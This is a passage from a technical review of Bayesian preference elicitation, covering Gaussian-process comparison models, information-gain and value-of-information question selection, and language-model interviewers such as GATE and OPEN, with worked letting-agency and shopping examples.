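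Teso and colleagues then replaced the computer catalogue's list of 120 machines with rules about which components fit together. This allowed more than 700,000 configurations, too many for the restricted rule even though it considers only $O(m)$ candidates. Their method could search the whole space, but it needed 50 to 70 answers on average to find a computer within 10% of the best one.

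## Gaussian-process models, and information against decision value

Guo and Sanner's system gives every attribute value its own weight and adds the weights up, which works badly for an attribute such as floor area. With a single weight, utility can only rise or fall steadily with size, although many clients want something in the middle. The agency could give each band of floor areas its own weight, but if the weights are independent, an answer about flats of 50 to 60 square metres gives no information about flats of 60 to 70. A Gaussian process avoids both problems by treating utility as an unknown smooth function.

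### A smooth function in place of weights

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any list of flats, it gives their utilities a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer chooses the mean, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which sets the covariance between the utilities of two flats. A common kernel is

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

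where $s$ is the standard deviation of each utility and $\ell$ is the length scale. Flats much closer together than $\ell$ have almost the same utility, and flats much further apart are almost unrelated. The additive model with Gaussian weights is a special case with a different kernel.

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani adapted Gaussian processes to comparisons in 2005. In their model, the person adds a little random noise to the utility $f$ of each item and picks the item with the higher total, so that

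$$P(u \text{ over } v \mid f) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(u) - f(v)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller response model.

Suppose floor area is the only attribute, with $s = 1$, a length scale of 20 square metres and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$. Every flat starts with an expected utility of 0. The client then says they prefer a flat of 50 square metres to one of 100, which raises the expected utility of the smaller flat to 0.45 and lowers that of the larger one to −0.45. A flat of 60 square metres rises to 0.35 because it is close in size to the one the client chose. A flat of 75, halfway between the two, stays at 0, and one of 20 rises to only 0.15. Under a linear utility, the same answer would have given the 20-square-metre flat the highest expected utility of the five.

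The kernel can also relate people to one another. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner objected in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (2010) that earlier Bayesian systems did not generalise from previous users to new ones. They defined a Gaussian process over the features of users and items together and learned its settings from previous users' preferences. A letting agency could then base its initial belief about a new client on the choices of similar clients, and would need to ask fewer questions.

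### Information gain for an unknown function

Expected information gain (EIG), measured as a drop in the entropy of the belief, is hard to compute for a Gaussian process. A function has infinitely many values, so the entropy of a belief about it is poorly defined. Even an approximation would require a separate update for each possible answer to each candidate question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both difficulties by using the form of EIG that concerns the answer:

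$$\text{BALD}(q) = H(r \mid q, D) - \mathbb{E}_{f \mid D}\, H(r \mid q, f)$$

Here $D$ is the set of answers so far. BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The score is high when the plausible utility functions each predict the answer confidently but disagree with one another, so the overall prediction is uncertain.

Houlsby and colleagues then turned comparisons into a classification problem. The difference $g(u, v) = f(u) - f(v)$ also follows a Gaussian process, with the kernel

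$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((u,v),(u',v')\big) = k(u,u') + k(v,v') - k(u,v') - k(v,u')$$

so a program that sorts single items into two classes can sort pairs instead. For any candidate pair, the approximate belief about $g$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$. The first term of BALD then has an exact formula. The second does not, so Houlsby and colleagues replaced the entropy of the answer, as a function of $g$, with the bell-shaped curve $\exp(-g^2 / (\pi \ln 2))$. The two curves never differ by more than 0.003 bits. With the noise scaled as in the floor-area example, the result is

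$$\text{BALD} \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + 1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + C^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma_g^2 + C^2)}\right)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$ and $C = \sqrt{\pi \ln 2 / 2} \approx 1.04$.

Before the client has answered any questions, a comparison of flats of 50 and 100 square metres has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma_g^2 = 1.91$, and the formula gives 0.40 bits. Comparing 50 with 60 gives 0.09 bits. Both answers are completely unpredictable, but flats of 50 and 60 square metres have nearly the same utility under every plausible function, so the client's answer would be mostly noise.

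Houlsby and colleagues used a cancer dataset to measure how much information a system loses if it picks questions with these approximations. The loss from the bell-shaped curve was 0.16%. The loss from the Gaussian approximation to the belief was 7.5% when they fitted it by expectation propagation, the repeated moment matching behind TrueSkill, and 42% when they used the Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the most probable function.

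They also compared BALD with other ways of choosing data on a range of classification tasks and three preference tasks, and it was consistently the best or among the best. Choosing the point whose answer was least predictable did badly on an artificial dataset with a noisy region, because it kept choosing points whose answers were random. BALD sometimes did poorly on its first few questions, possibly because the kernel's settings were fixed in advance. All these tests measured accuracy on unseen data, which rewards learning the whole function, whereas a recommender has to find only one good item.

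### What to maximise

Suppose a client who never makes mistakes is choosing among four flats. With probability 0.8, flat A is worth 10 and flat B is worth 6, and with probability 0.2 these values are reversed. Of flats C and D, one is worth 3 and the other 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one.

| Question | EIG (bits) | EVOI | Expected utility of the better flat in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
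| C or D | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| A or B | 0.72 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| A or C | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |

Without asking anything, the agency would recommend flat A, with an expected utility of 9.2. Asking about C and D gives one bit of information, but the agency would still recommend A. Asking about A and B gives less information but raises the expected utility of the recommendation to 10, so its expected value of information (EVOI) is 0.8.

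An agency that maximised EIG would ask about C and D before A and B, wasting one question. If the list had fifty independent pairs of poor flats like C and D, it would waste fifty. EVOI is therefore the better objective when the questions are meant to help recommend something from a known list. EIG makes more sense when it isn't yet settled what decision the answers will inform. Houlsby and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a designer may not know in advance how the system will use what it learns, or may want it to do well on several tasks.

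### The best shortlist is also the best question

EVOI takes a lot of computation because the system has to update the belief for each possible answer and then search for the best recommendation. The last column of the table can be computed without either step, and it is highest for the question with the highest EVOI. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved a result that explains this match in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*. A set of items can serve as a shortlist, whose value is the expected utility of the item the person picks from it, or as a question, whose value is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the person has picked. If people answer without error, the best shortlist of a given size is also the best question of that size.

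The proof turns any question into a shortlist that is worth at least as much. In the agency example, the two types of client are equally likely. The quiet flat is worth 4 to one type and 1 to the other, the central flat is worth the reverse, and the compromise flat is worth 3.9 to both. The list also has a shabby quiet flat and a shabby central flat, each worth half as much as the better version. If the agency asks the client to choose between the two shabby flats, the answer reveals the client's type, and the agency can then recommend a flat worth 4. The proof replaces each shabby flat with the flat the agency would recommend if the client chose it. This gives a shortlist of the good quiet flat and the good central flat, from which either type of client picks a flat worth 4. Any set of flats is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a shortlist, so no question can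 beat asking the client to choose from the best shortlist.

In this example, the best shortlist leaves out the compromise flat, which has the highest expected utility. A shortlist of the top two flats by expected utility would include it and be worth 3.95. Guo and Sanner consider only pairs that contain the current best item, which would also exclude the best shortlist. This would do no harm here, because comparing the compromise flat with the quiet one also reveals the client's type.

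Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, show that the best shortlist to recommend can still be the best question to ask next when people make mistakes. This holds for sets of up to a given size if each wrong item has the same small probability of being chosen, however bad it is. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best shortlist is only nearly the best question. For pairs, it falls short by at most $0.279/\gamma$ units of utility, where $\gamma$ multiplies the utility difference in the response model.

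This guarantee is useful only when the stakes are large compared with the noise. With $\gamma = 1$, the bound is 0.279, but in the example even a perfectly answered question improves the recommendation by only 0.1. A question that does not improve the recommendation at all could therefore still satisfy the bound. The comparison between the quiet and central flats is such a question, because the agency would still recommend the compromise flat after one noisy answer.

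When the result applies, a website can show its most promising products and learn from the customer's choice without sacrificing either aim. If answers are error-free, it also never needs to ask about imaginary products, a practice that behavioural researchers often criticise. If answers are error-free or have a constant error rate, adding items to a shortlist has diminishing returns, so a program can build a good shortlist one item at a time instead of checking every combination.

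### Searching for the best option by comparison

Bayesian optimisation applies similar ideas when the options form a continuous range, such as the settings of a machine. It searches for the option with the best value of an unknown function, using a belief about the function to choose which option to try next. The rule for choosing is called the acquisition function. PEBOL, a later system, applies the method to questions worded by a language model.

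In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied functions that a system can query only through comparisons, which they call duels. They fitted a Gaussian process to the outcomes of duels and scored each option by its probability of beating a randomly chosen rival. The option with the highest score is the current best guess. Their most successful acquisition function draws one function from the fitted Gaussian process and picks the option that scores highest under it. It then picks the opponent against which that option's probability of winning is most uncertain. Like BALD, this second step ignores uncertainty that comes only from noise, so the system does not keep repeating duels between near-equals.

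They tested the method on four standard functions of one or two variables, with 200 duels per run and 20 runs. This acquisition function did best on all four. A rule based on expected improvement took so long to compute that they ran it on only one function, where it concentrated too much on early favourites. On one of the two-variable functions, a method that treats options as unrelated needed about 4,000 duels to come close to converging. The Gaussian process needs fewer duels because each one also provides information about similar options. Even so, 200 comparisons would suit a website with many visitors better than a single client.

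In engineering, the options themselves may take a long time to evaluate. A car designer can compare two combinations of weight and crash safety, but may need a long simulation to learn which combination a design would achieve. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, used one Gaussian process to predict a design's outcomes and another to model the designer's utility over those outcomes. The designer can then compare predicted outcomes without waiting for the next simulation.

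Their acquisition function is the expected utility of the best option, EUBO, which is the value of a pair as a shortlist:

$$\text{EUBO}(y_1, y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{g(y_1), g(y_2)\}\big]$$

where $g$ is now the utility function. Lin and colleagues proved that the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest EVOI if answers are free of error. With noise of size $\lambda$ in the response model, it falls short of the best error-free question by at most about $0.43\lambda$. When the belief is Gaussian, EUBO has a simple closed form:

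$$\text{EUBO} = \mu_1 \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{s_d}\right) + \mu_2 \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{s_d}\right) + s_d\, \phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{s_d}\right)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the expected utilities and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of their difference.

The formula also explains why Guo and Sanner's "simplified" rule, which compares the current best item with the rival that has the highest expected loss, comes close to maximising EUBO among pairs that include the current best. For these pairs, EUBO equals the current best's expected utility plus the expected loss from passing over the other item. The simplified rule was also far faster than the rule Guo and Sanner recommended.

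Lin and colleagues' main experiments used four design problems with 3 to 9 outcomes. The simulated users chose the worse option 10% of the time, however much worse it was, which is a much harder test than Guo and Sanner's. Each run alternated between simulations and questions, with three rounds of 25 comparisons, and the results are averages over 30 runs. EUBO consistently found the best designs, and only a search that knew the true utility function did better. Asking all 75 questions in one session after the first batch of simulations worked about as well, so the designer would need to be interrupted only once.

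In the experiments, BALD was only slightly worse than EUBO in a single session of questions when both rules chose from outcomes that the first Gaussian process predicted to be achievable. EUBO did worse when it could ask about any combination of outcomes, because it asked about some that no design could produce. On these problems, excluding irrelevant options was an important part of asking good questions, whichever objective the system used. The comparison may be slightly unfair to BALD, since Lin and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which had lost 42% of the available information on the dataset Houlsby and colleagues used.

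Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, applied EUBO to problems where the outcomes take little computation but the objectives conflict. Their system begins with between 12 and 30 random comparisons, depending on the number of design variables, and then chooses 50 more. Finally, it offers a menu of designs, selected by the EUBO formula extended to more than two options.

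They tested it on four problems with 3, 6, 9 and 9 objectives. The best version overall modelled utility as a function of the objectives and searched for designs during the interview. The alternative was to ask only about a precomputed set of designs representing the possible trade-offs. This did better with three objectives, but with more objectives its early progress tended to stall because the set was too coarse. Menus of 4 or 16 designs generally gave better results than a single recommendation, especially after few or noisy answers.

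The simulated users in the main tests made no mistakes. In a separate test, they chose wrongly in about 15% or 30% of comparisons between two designs from the top 1%, and the system learned more slowly but continued to improve. Huber and colleagues compared only versions of their own method, all of which used EUBO, though one resembles an earlier system. The results support the overall design but do not show that EUBO selects better questions than BALD. A run also takes 62 to 80 answers in total, which is a lot to ask of one person.

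### Planning further ahead

All these rules are myopic, meaning that they look only one question ahead. EVOI can be zero for every pair because no single answer would change the recommendation, as happens when the compromise flat is on the list and answers are noisy. EUBO is less prone to this problem because it ranks pairs by their value as shortlists. It would still pick the quiet and central flats, and a second answer that agreed with the first would then change the recommendation. But EUBO doesn't plan for that second answer, and it isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem in every case.

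Lin and colleagues rejected planning ahead because existing methods take several minutes per question. Wang and colleagues made it practical for small problems with their tree search. Their system uses an additive utility function instead of a Gaussian process, and aims for the largest total reduction in the variance of the belief. In 466 of 640 simulated cases, the belief ended with a lower variance than under the strongest one-step rule. The cases had 6 to 10 options, 2 to 5 attributes and up to 8 questions.

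That one-step rule is instead designed to reduce uncertainty about which option in each pair the person prefers. By that measure, the tree search still did better, but in only 408 cases. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the one-step rule that looks two questions ahead. It did no better than the original, with a lower variance in 312 cases and a higher one in 328. They did not test a one-step rule that reduces variance, so it is hard to tell how much of the tree search's advantage comes from planning and how much from its different objective. They also did not measure whether the system would have recommended better options.

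### Doing without a prior

A Bayesian system also needs a prior, which may be wrong. Viappiani and Boutilier offer an alternative that uses no probabilities. An item's maximum regret is the most the person could lose by accepting it instead of their true favourite. The system keeps all the utility functions that fit the answers so far and recommends the item with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, the compromise flat has a maximum regret of 0.1 and the quiet flat has one of 3, so the agency recommends the compromise. For the next question, the system can simply ask the person to compare the recommended item with the one they could most regret missing if they accepted it. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the best shortlist is also the best question when both are judged by worst-case regret instead of expected utility.

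Because the regret rule ignores probabilities, it would still choose the compromise if 99% of similar clients wanted quiet, even though the agency would do better on average to recommend the quiet flat. Mistaken answers are a bigger problem, because the rule treats every answer as a hard constraint. Wang and colleagues' experiments give an idea of the size of this effect, although they compared the Bayesian method with a different constraint method. They measured how much support each method gave to the person's true preferences on eight real datasets. When all the answers were correct, the constraint method was slightly ahead on seven datasets. When 10% were wrong, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead on all eight, and with 30% wrong its lead was larger. On the smallest dataset, the Bayesian method scored 0.936 and the constraint method 0.959 with no mistakes, compared with 0.856 and 0.799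 when 30% of answers were wrong.

A designer can also make the prior less arbitrary by learning it from earlier users, as Bonilla and colleagues did. If there are no earlier users, the choice of prior matters most for the first few questions. Houlsby and colleagues suggest picking those questions at random, then fitting the kernel's settings to the answers.

### Choosing comparisons to train reward models

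Developers also use comparisons to train reward models, which guide the training of a robot or language model by scoring its behaviour or output. People have to supply the comparisons, so it helps to choose informative ones. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, used a Gaussian process to learn reward functions for robots from actively chosen comparisons, since people find it hard to specify everything a robot should do. The BALD objective also works for reward models, with the model's parameters replacing the person's utility function. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies it to the weights of a decision-maker's utility function and estimates the entropies by sampling. Information gain suits reward models better than a letting agency, because a reward model has to score many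 outputs that do not exist yet and there is no single recommendation to improve. But it can still waste questions on irrelevant comparisons, such as those between two outputs so poor that the trained system would never produce either.

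## Entropy reduction with a language model in a shopping task

The systems described so far rely on attributes that a designer listed in advance. Guo and Sanner's system can learn how much a client values a quiet street only if the catalogue records which streets are quiet, and a client who needs somewhere to practise the trumpet cannot say so. Language models loosen this restriction because they can ask about anything, interpret a reply in ordinary words, and judge from a product's written description whether it fits the reply. In 2023, researchers tried language models both as interviewers and as components of a Bayesian system.

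### GATE: a model that writes its own questions

The simplest approach is to prompt a language model to interview the person. Li, Tamkin and colleagues call this generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023). Their prompt gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and tells it to write the question whose answer would reveal the most. They tried three kinds of question: invented examples for the person to judge, yes/no questions, and open-ended questions. A second prompt shows GPT-4 the finished conversation and a new case, and asks for the probability that the person would say yes to it.

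The GATE experiment had 388 participants and three tasks, with between 19 and 31 participants for each combination of task and method. In the first task, GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 online articles a person would want to read. In the second, it predicted their moral judgements of 28 situations in which someone steals a loaf of bread, and in the third, which of 54 strings of text they would accept as well-formed email addresses. Participants spent up to five minutes on the interview and then judged all the test cases. Some wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. In the article task, two further groups labelled real news articles, which the system chose at random or for variety.

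Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each participant's actual judgements, and how quickly this rose during the five minutes. All three kinds of question did better than no interview in all three tasks, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with invented examples. Open-ended questions did better than every alternative to GATE on articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions on the moral task. Part of this advantage came from predictions improving faster. When Li and colleagues compared only the final predictions, GATE was still generally ahead, but not always significantly. The 2023 version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* also reports that yes/no questions did better than written descriptions in every task, though again the difference on the moral task was not significant.

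People were not very good at describing their own preferences. Those who wrote about their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu".

GATE has no explicit belief, however, and does not calculate how informative a question is. It only prompts the model for the most informative one. When Li and colleagues tried the open model Mixtral, it predicted about as well as GPT-4 but tended to get stuck on one topic. One participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction and was still answering questions about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral's next question was whether they had read about running as preparation for an apocalypse. Dou and Liu later tried to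 improve such interviews in *TO-GATE* by optimising whole dialogues. Li and colleagues had suggested adding an explicit treatment of uncertainty.

### A belief over the products on a list

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, combine entropy reduction with a language model. They illustrate the weakness of plain prompting with six phone cases, five of them plastic. They told GPT-4 to identify the case a customer wanted using at most three yes/no questions. It first asked whether the case was plastic, which provides 0.65 bits of information on average, and it used five questions in all despite the limit. Asking whether the case was green would have split the cases two to four and provided 0.92 bits on average, and two more questions would then always have been enough to identify the case.

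Their algorithm keeps GPT-4 as the writer of questions but takes the choice away from it. It assumes that the customer wants exactly one product $x$ on a list of $n$, and starts with the same probability for each:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{n}$$

At each turn, GPT-4 reads the product descriptions and the conversation so far and proposes eight yes/no questions. (The published prompt asks for ten.) The algorithm then needs to know how a customer who wanted each product would answer each question. It gets this from GPT-4 too, with a prompt that shows a single product description and tells the model to answer as someone who wants to buy that product. If the description doesn't mention a feature, the model must say no. The resulting response model contains only zeros and ones:

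$$P(a \mid x, q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a customer who wants } x \text{ would answer } a \text{ to } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After a conversation $c$ with questions $q_1, \dots, q_m$ and answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the belief is

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x) \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid x, q_i)$$

A product that contradicts any answer drops to zero, and the remaining products share the probability equally. To choose the next question, the algorithm works out how much uncertainty each of the eight would leave on average, and asks the one that would leave the least:

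$$q^* = \arg\min_q \sum_a P(a \mid c, q)\, H(x \mid c, q, a)$$

Since the current entropy is the same for all eight questions, this one has the highest expected information gain (EIG). Because the assumed answers contain no noise, its answer is also the hardest to predict, which means it divides the remaining products most evenly.

In an example about hair serums, Piriyakulkij and colleagues compare their algorithm's choice of question with GPT-4's own. The algorithm considered three questions, with expected entropies of 1.61, 1.80 and 1.98 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). For ten products, these values correspond to splits of five against five, two against eight, and one against nine. The algorithm chose the question with the lowest expected entropy, which was whether the product should target damaged hair, while GPT-4's own first question was whether the customer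 wanted a serum containing ginger.

The method requires considerable extra computation. Eight candidate questions about ten products require 80 judgements before the customer sees the first question, and a letting agency with 500 flats would need 4,000. Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept this because the method saves the customer effort and they expect language models to become cheaper to run.

### Two objectives with the same answer

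Piriyakulkij and colleagues also considered choosing the question that is expected to change the belief most. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one:

$$D(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a) \log_2 \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x)}$$

They proved that this picks the same question as minimising the expected entropy, using the fact that their belief is always uniform over the remaining products. The result doesn't depend on that. The average of $D(a)$ over the possible answers is

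$$\sum_a P(a)\, D(a) = -\sum_a P(a)\, H(x \mid a) \;-\; \sum_x \Big[ \sum_a P(a)\, P(x \mid a) \Big] \log_2 P(x)$$

The sum in square brackets is the average of the possible posteriors. In a consistent Bayesian model this equals the prior $P(x)$, because a person cannot expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction. The last term, including its minus sign, is then the prior entropy $H(x)$, and the whole expression becomes

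$$H(x) - \sum_a P(a)\, H(x \mid a)$$

The expected reduction in entropy about the product after an answer is the expected information gain (EIG), which equals the mutual information between the answer and the product. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer state this identity for any prior in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011), and *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies it to questions that a system asks an expert about cause and effect.

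The two measures agree only on average. Suppose a letting agency is 90% sure that a client wants a quiet flat. It asks a question that clients answer in line with their actual preference 90% of the time.

| Answer | Probability | Fall in entropy (bits) | Change in belief (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Surprising | 0.18 | −0.53 | 0.74 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.21 |

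A surprising answer changes the agency's belief a great deal but leaves it at 50/50, more uncertain than before. In the shopping system, the measures agree for every answer because each answer only removes products from an even distribution. The measures can disagree even on average if the answer probabilities don't come from the belief, as in Guo and Sanner's "uninformed" rule.

### Ten products and four questions

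With ten products on the list, the system starts with $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits of uncertainty. The table shows how much one question reduces this uncertainty, depending on how many products fit the answer "yes". The last column gives the chance of naming the right product if the system then has to guess.

| Products that fit "yes" | Expected remaining entropy (bits) | EIG (bits) | Chance of naming the target |
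|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.97 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.85 | 0.47 | 20% |
| 0 or 10 | 3.32 | 0 | 10% |

Any question that divides the list raises the chance of guessing the right product from 10% to 20%. After an even split, the system guesses one product out of five. After a split of one against nine, the answer identifies the product a tenth of the time and otherwise leaves a one-in-nine chance of guessing it, which also comes to 20% overall. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the same for all these questions, so a myopic system that used it would have no reason to prefer an even split.

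The benefit of an even split comes with the later questions. If the possible answers sort the ten products into $g$ groups, the system can name one product per group, and its chance of being right is $g/10$. Three yes/no answers have only eight possible sequences, so the chance after three questions is at most 80%.

| Questions asked | Splitting as evenly as possible | Asking about one product at a time |
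|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |

With the most even splits, the first three questions provide 1.00, 0.97 and 0.95 bits, which leaves only 0.40 for the fourth. Here, choosing questions by EIG gives some of the benefit of planning ahead, even though EIG accounts for only the next answer. The algorithm can reach these figures only if GPT-4 proposes questions that divide the products evenly, and whether it does depends on how the products differ.

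### The shopping experiment

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the algorithm on 150 shopping tasks. Each task used ten products of one type, such as phone cases or HDMI cables. The products came from WebShop, a benchmark built on real product listings. One of the ten, chosen at random, was the target. GPT-4 simulated the customer, with the target's description in its prompt.

The experiment compared the algorithm with two baselines, also based on GPT-4. One was a plain prompt to act as a seller and ask the next yes/no question. The other was ReAct, a method in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action. All three used the same belief to decide which products were still possible, and differed only in the questions they asked. If several products remained at the end, the score was the average reward for picking one of them at random.

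With a reward of 1 for the target and 0 for anything else, the algorithm did significantly better than both competitors from the second question onwards. It had no advantage after one question, as the ten-product calculation predicts. Its score after three questions was higher than either competitor's after four, which implies that the competitors found the target less than about 80% of the time after four questions. Four even splits would have found it every time. The algorithm gained more information than the competitors from each of the first three questions. The plain prompt gained more from the fourth, when the algorithm had little left to learn.

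Piriyakulkij and colleagues also used a graded reward between 0 and 1, which gives partial credit for a product similar to the target. They describe it as WebShop's measure of overlapping text and attributes, although their appendix also contains a prompt for GPT-4 to rate the similarity from 1 to 10. The algorithm was again ahead from the second question onward.

The test was easy because the simulated customer used the same GPT-4 prompt as the system's own judgements, with the model's randomness set to zero. A customer who wanted a particular serum should therefore always have given the answer the system predicted for that serum. So the experiment shows that even splits beat GPT-4's own choice of questions when the system predicts answers perfectly. Real customers would often disagree with GPT-4 about whether a product suits damaged hair. Li and colleagues tested both real participants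 and invented people played by GPT-4, and found that the simulated results matched the human ones for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements.

### One target and no room for error

Because the judgements are all 0 or 1, a single answer that differs from the system's prediction for the right product removes that product permanently. If one answer in ten differs in this way, the right product has only a 66% chance of remaining after four questions. If the answers rule out all ten products, the belief is undefined. The system is Bayesian in form, but it treats answers as hard constraints, which is what Wang and colleagues objected to in older methods. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0, a product that contradicted one answer would keep a ninth of the probability of a product that fitted every answer, and later answers could raise it again. BED-LLM, a later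 system, uses graded probabilities of this kind.

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) measured how such errors add up in a similar game. One copy of a language model had to identify a paragraph by asking yes/no questions of another copy, which saw only that paragraph. The first copy got the minimum number of questions needed to identify the paragraph, from two for 4 paragraphs to ten for 1,024. The five best of six models won 95% of the smallest games and 55% of the largest, and each extra question cut the win rate by about 7%. Wrong answers caused roughly half of all losses, even though the questions were about facts in a short text.

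Assuming a single target also limits what the system can learn. Many shoppers would be happy with several of the ten serums and don't care whether theirs contains ginger. Guo and Sanner's system accepts "indifferent" as an answer, but here the shopper has to say yes or no, and either answer may remove products they would have liked. The belief also doesn't record that some products are better substitutes than others. Suppose three serums remain, and two of them are nearly identical. If the reward is 1 for the target, 0.9 for a near-identical substitute and 0.2 for a poor one, recommending one of the pair has an expected reward of 0.70, against 0.47 for the third serum. The algorithm picks one of the three at random, which gives an average of 0.62.

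A model with weighted attributes could represent these differences, and OPEN combines such a model with comparison questions. Comparisons would also suit shoppers who can say which of two serums they prefer but don't know which features they want.

### Better questioners since GPT-4

GPT-4's results from 2023 are weak evidence of how well current models choose questions. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) measured the information that smaller open models gained when they tried to identify one of 40 cities. The best was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters that reasons before it asks. When it could see which cities remained, it gained 0.78 bits per question and needed 7.1 turns on average. A version of the same size without reasoning gained 0.70 bits and needed 8.0 turns. The gap was much larger when the models had to keep track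 of the cities themselves, with the reasoning version finding the city in 93% of games and the other in 10%.

The models that Potash tested were larger and more recent. For two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, 49% of the answers to opening questions were "yes", so each answer gave close to a full bit of information. The lowest share was 22%, for Claude Opus 5, which corresponds to 0.76 bits. Some of that shortfall came from wrong answers, since this model often answered "no" when the paragraph showed that the answer was "yes". An algorithm that selects the question with the most even split helps less when the model already asks such questions unaided.

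Some of these even splits would be useless in a shop, however. With 64 or more paragraphs, between a fifth and a quarter of the questions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were about the alphabet, such as whether the title began with a letter from A to G. *Game of Thought* (2026) reports that a prompt to split the items as evenly as possible also led to questions about first letters in a game of twenty questions. The researchers then told the model to avoid them because people might find them hard to answer. In the shopping task, a question about whether the serum's name begins with a letter from A to M could have the highest EIG of the eight. GPT-4 could answer it as the simulated customer because it is given the product description, but a person who wants help choosing a serum doesn't yet know its name.

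## OPEN and comparison questions over language-model features

A system that gives each attribute its own weight can identify two hair serums as close substitutes, but someone must first choose the attributes. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to choose the attributes and an older kind of Bayesian model to choose the questions. Their system, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), learns which news articles a person would want to read.

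### Ten topics from GPT-4

OPEN first prompts GPT-4 to list ten topics that may affect which article a person picks, ordered from most to least likely to be of interest. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to cover a broad range and leave out topics on which the person's preference would be obvious. In the study, the ten topics included politics, technology, business, sport, travel, food and science.

The utility of an article is a weighted sum of its values on the ten topics, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer. OPEN uses GPT-4's ordering to set the prior. The weight of topic $i$ has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

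$$s_i = \sigma\,(1.2 - 0.12\,i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same for every topic. A mean of zero implies that OPEN does not expect people to like the top topic, only that they will feel strongly about it one way or the other. This fits the prompt poorly, since the prompt asks which topics are likely to interest people. If almost everyone enjoys reading about food, GPT-4 should put food near the top, but people's weights for it would then be similar and a question about it would reveal little.

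Handa and colleagues do not say whether $i$ runs from 0 to 9 or from 1 to 10. The factor in brackets falls from 1.2 to 0.12 if $i$ starts at 0, and from 1.08 to 0 if it starts at 1. Starting at 1 would fix the tenth weight at zero, and no answer could change it. They presumably meant to start at 0, and anyone rebuilding the system should too. They also do not give a value for $\sigma$, although it affects how consistent people's answers are assumed to be. Larger weights mean larger differences in utility, and the Bradley–Terry model then predicts fewer mistakes.

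### Choosing among 990 comparisons

Each option in a question combines two of the ten topics. Handa and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this gave the best balance between the effort of answering and the information gained. There are 45 ways to choose two topics from ten, so there are $45 \times 44 / 2 = 990$ pairs of different options. In 360 of these pairs, the options share a topic, which cancels out and leaves a comparison between two single topics. Each of those comparisons appears eight times, once for each topic the options could share, so the model chooses from only 675 distinct questions.

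OPEN calculates the expected information gain (EIG) of every question and asks the one with the highest. Before the first answer, it gives each option an even chance of being chosen, so the EIG depends only on how widely the difference in utility between the options varies. Apart from sampling noise, the first question therefore always uses GPT-4's top four topics, two against two. If $\sigma$ is 1 and the index starts at 0, this question has an EIG of 0.34 bits, compared with 0.07 bits for a question about the bottom four. A poor ordering from GPT-4 would waste the first few questions.

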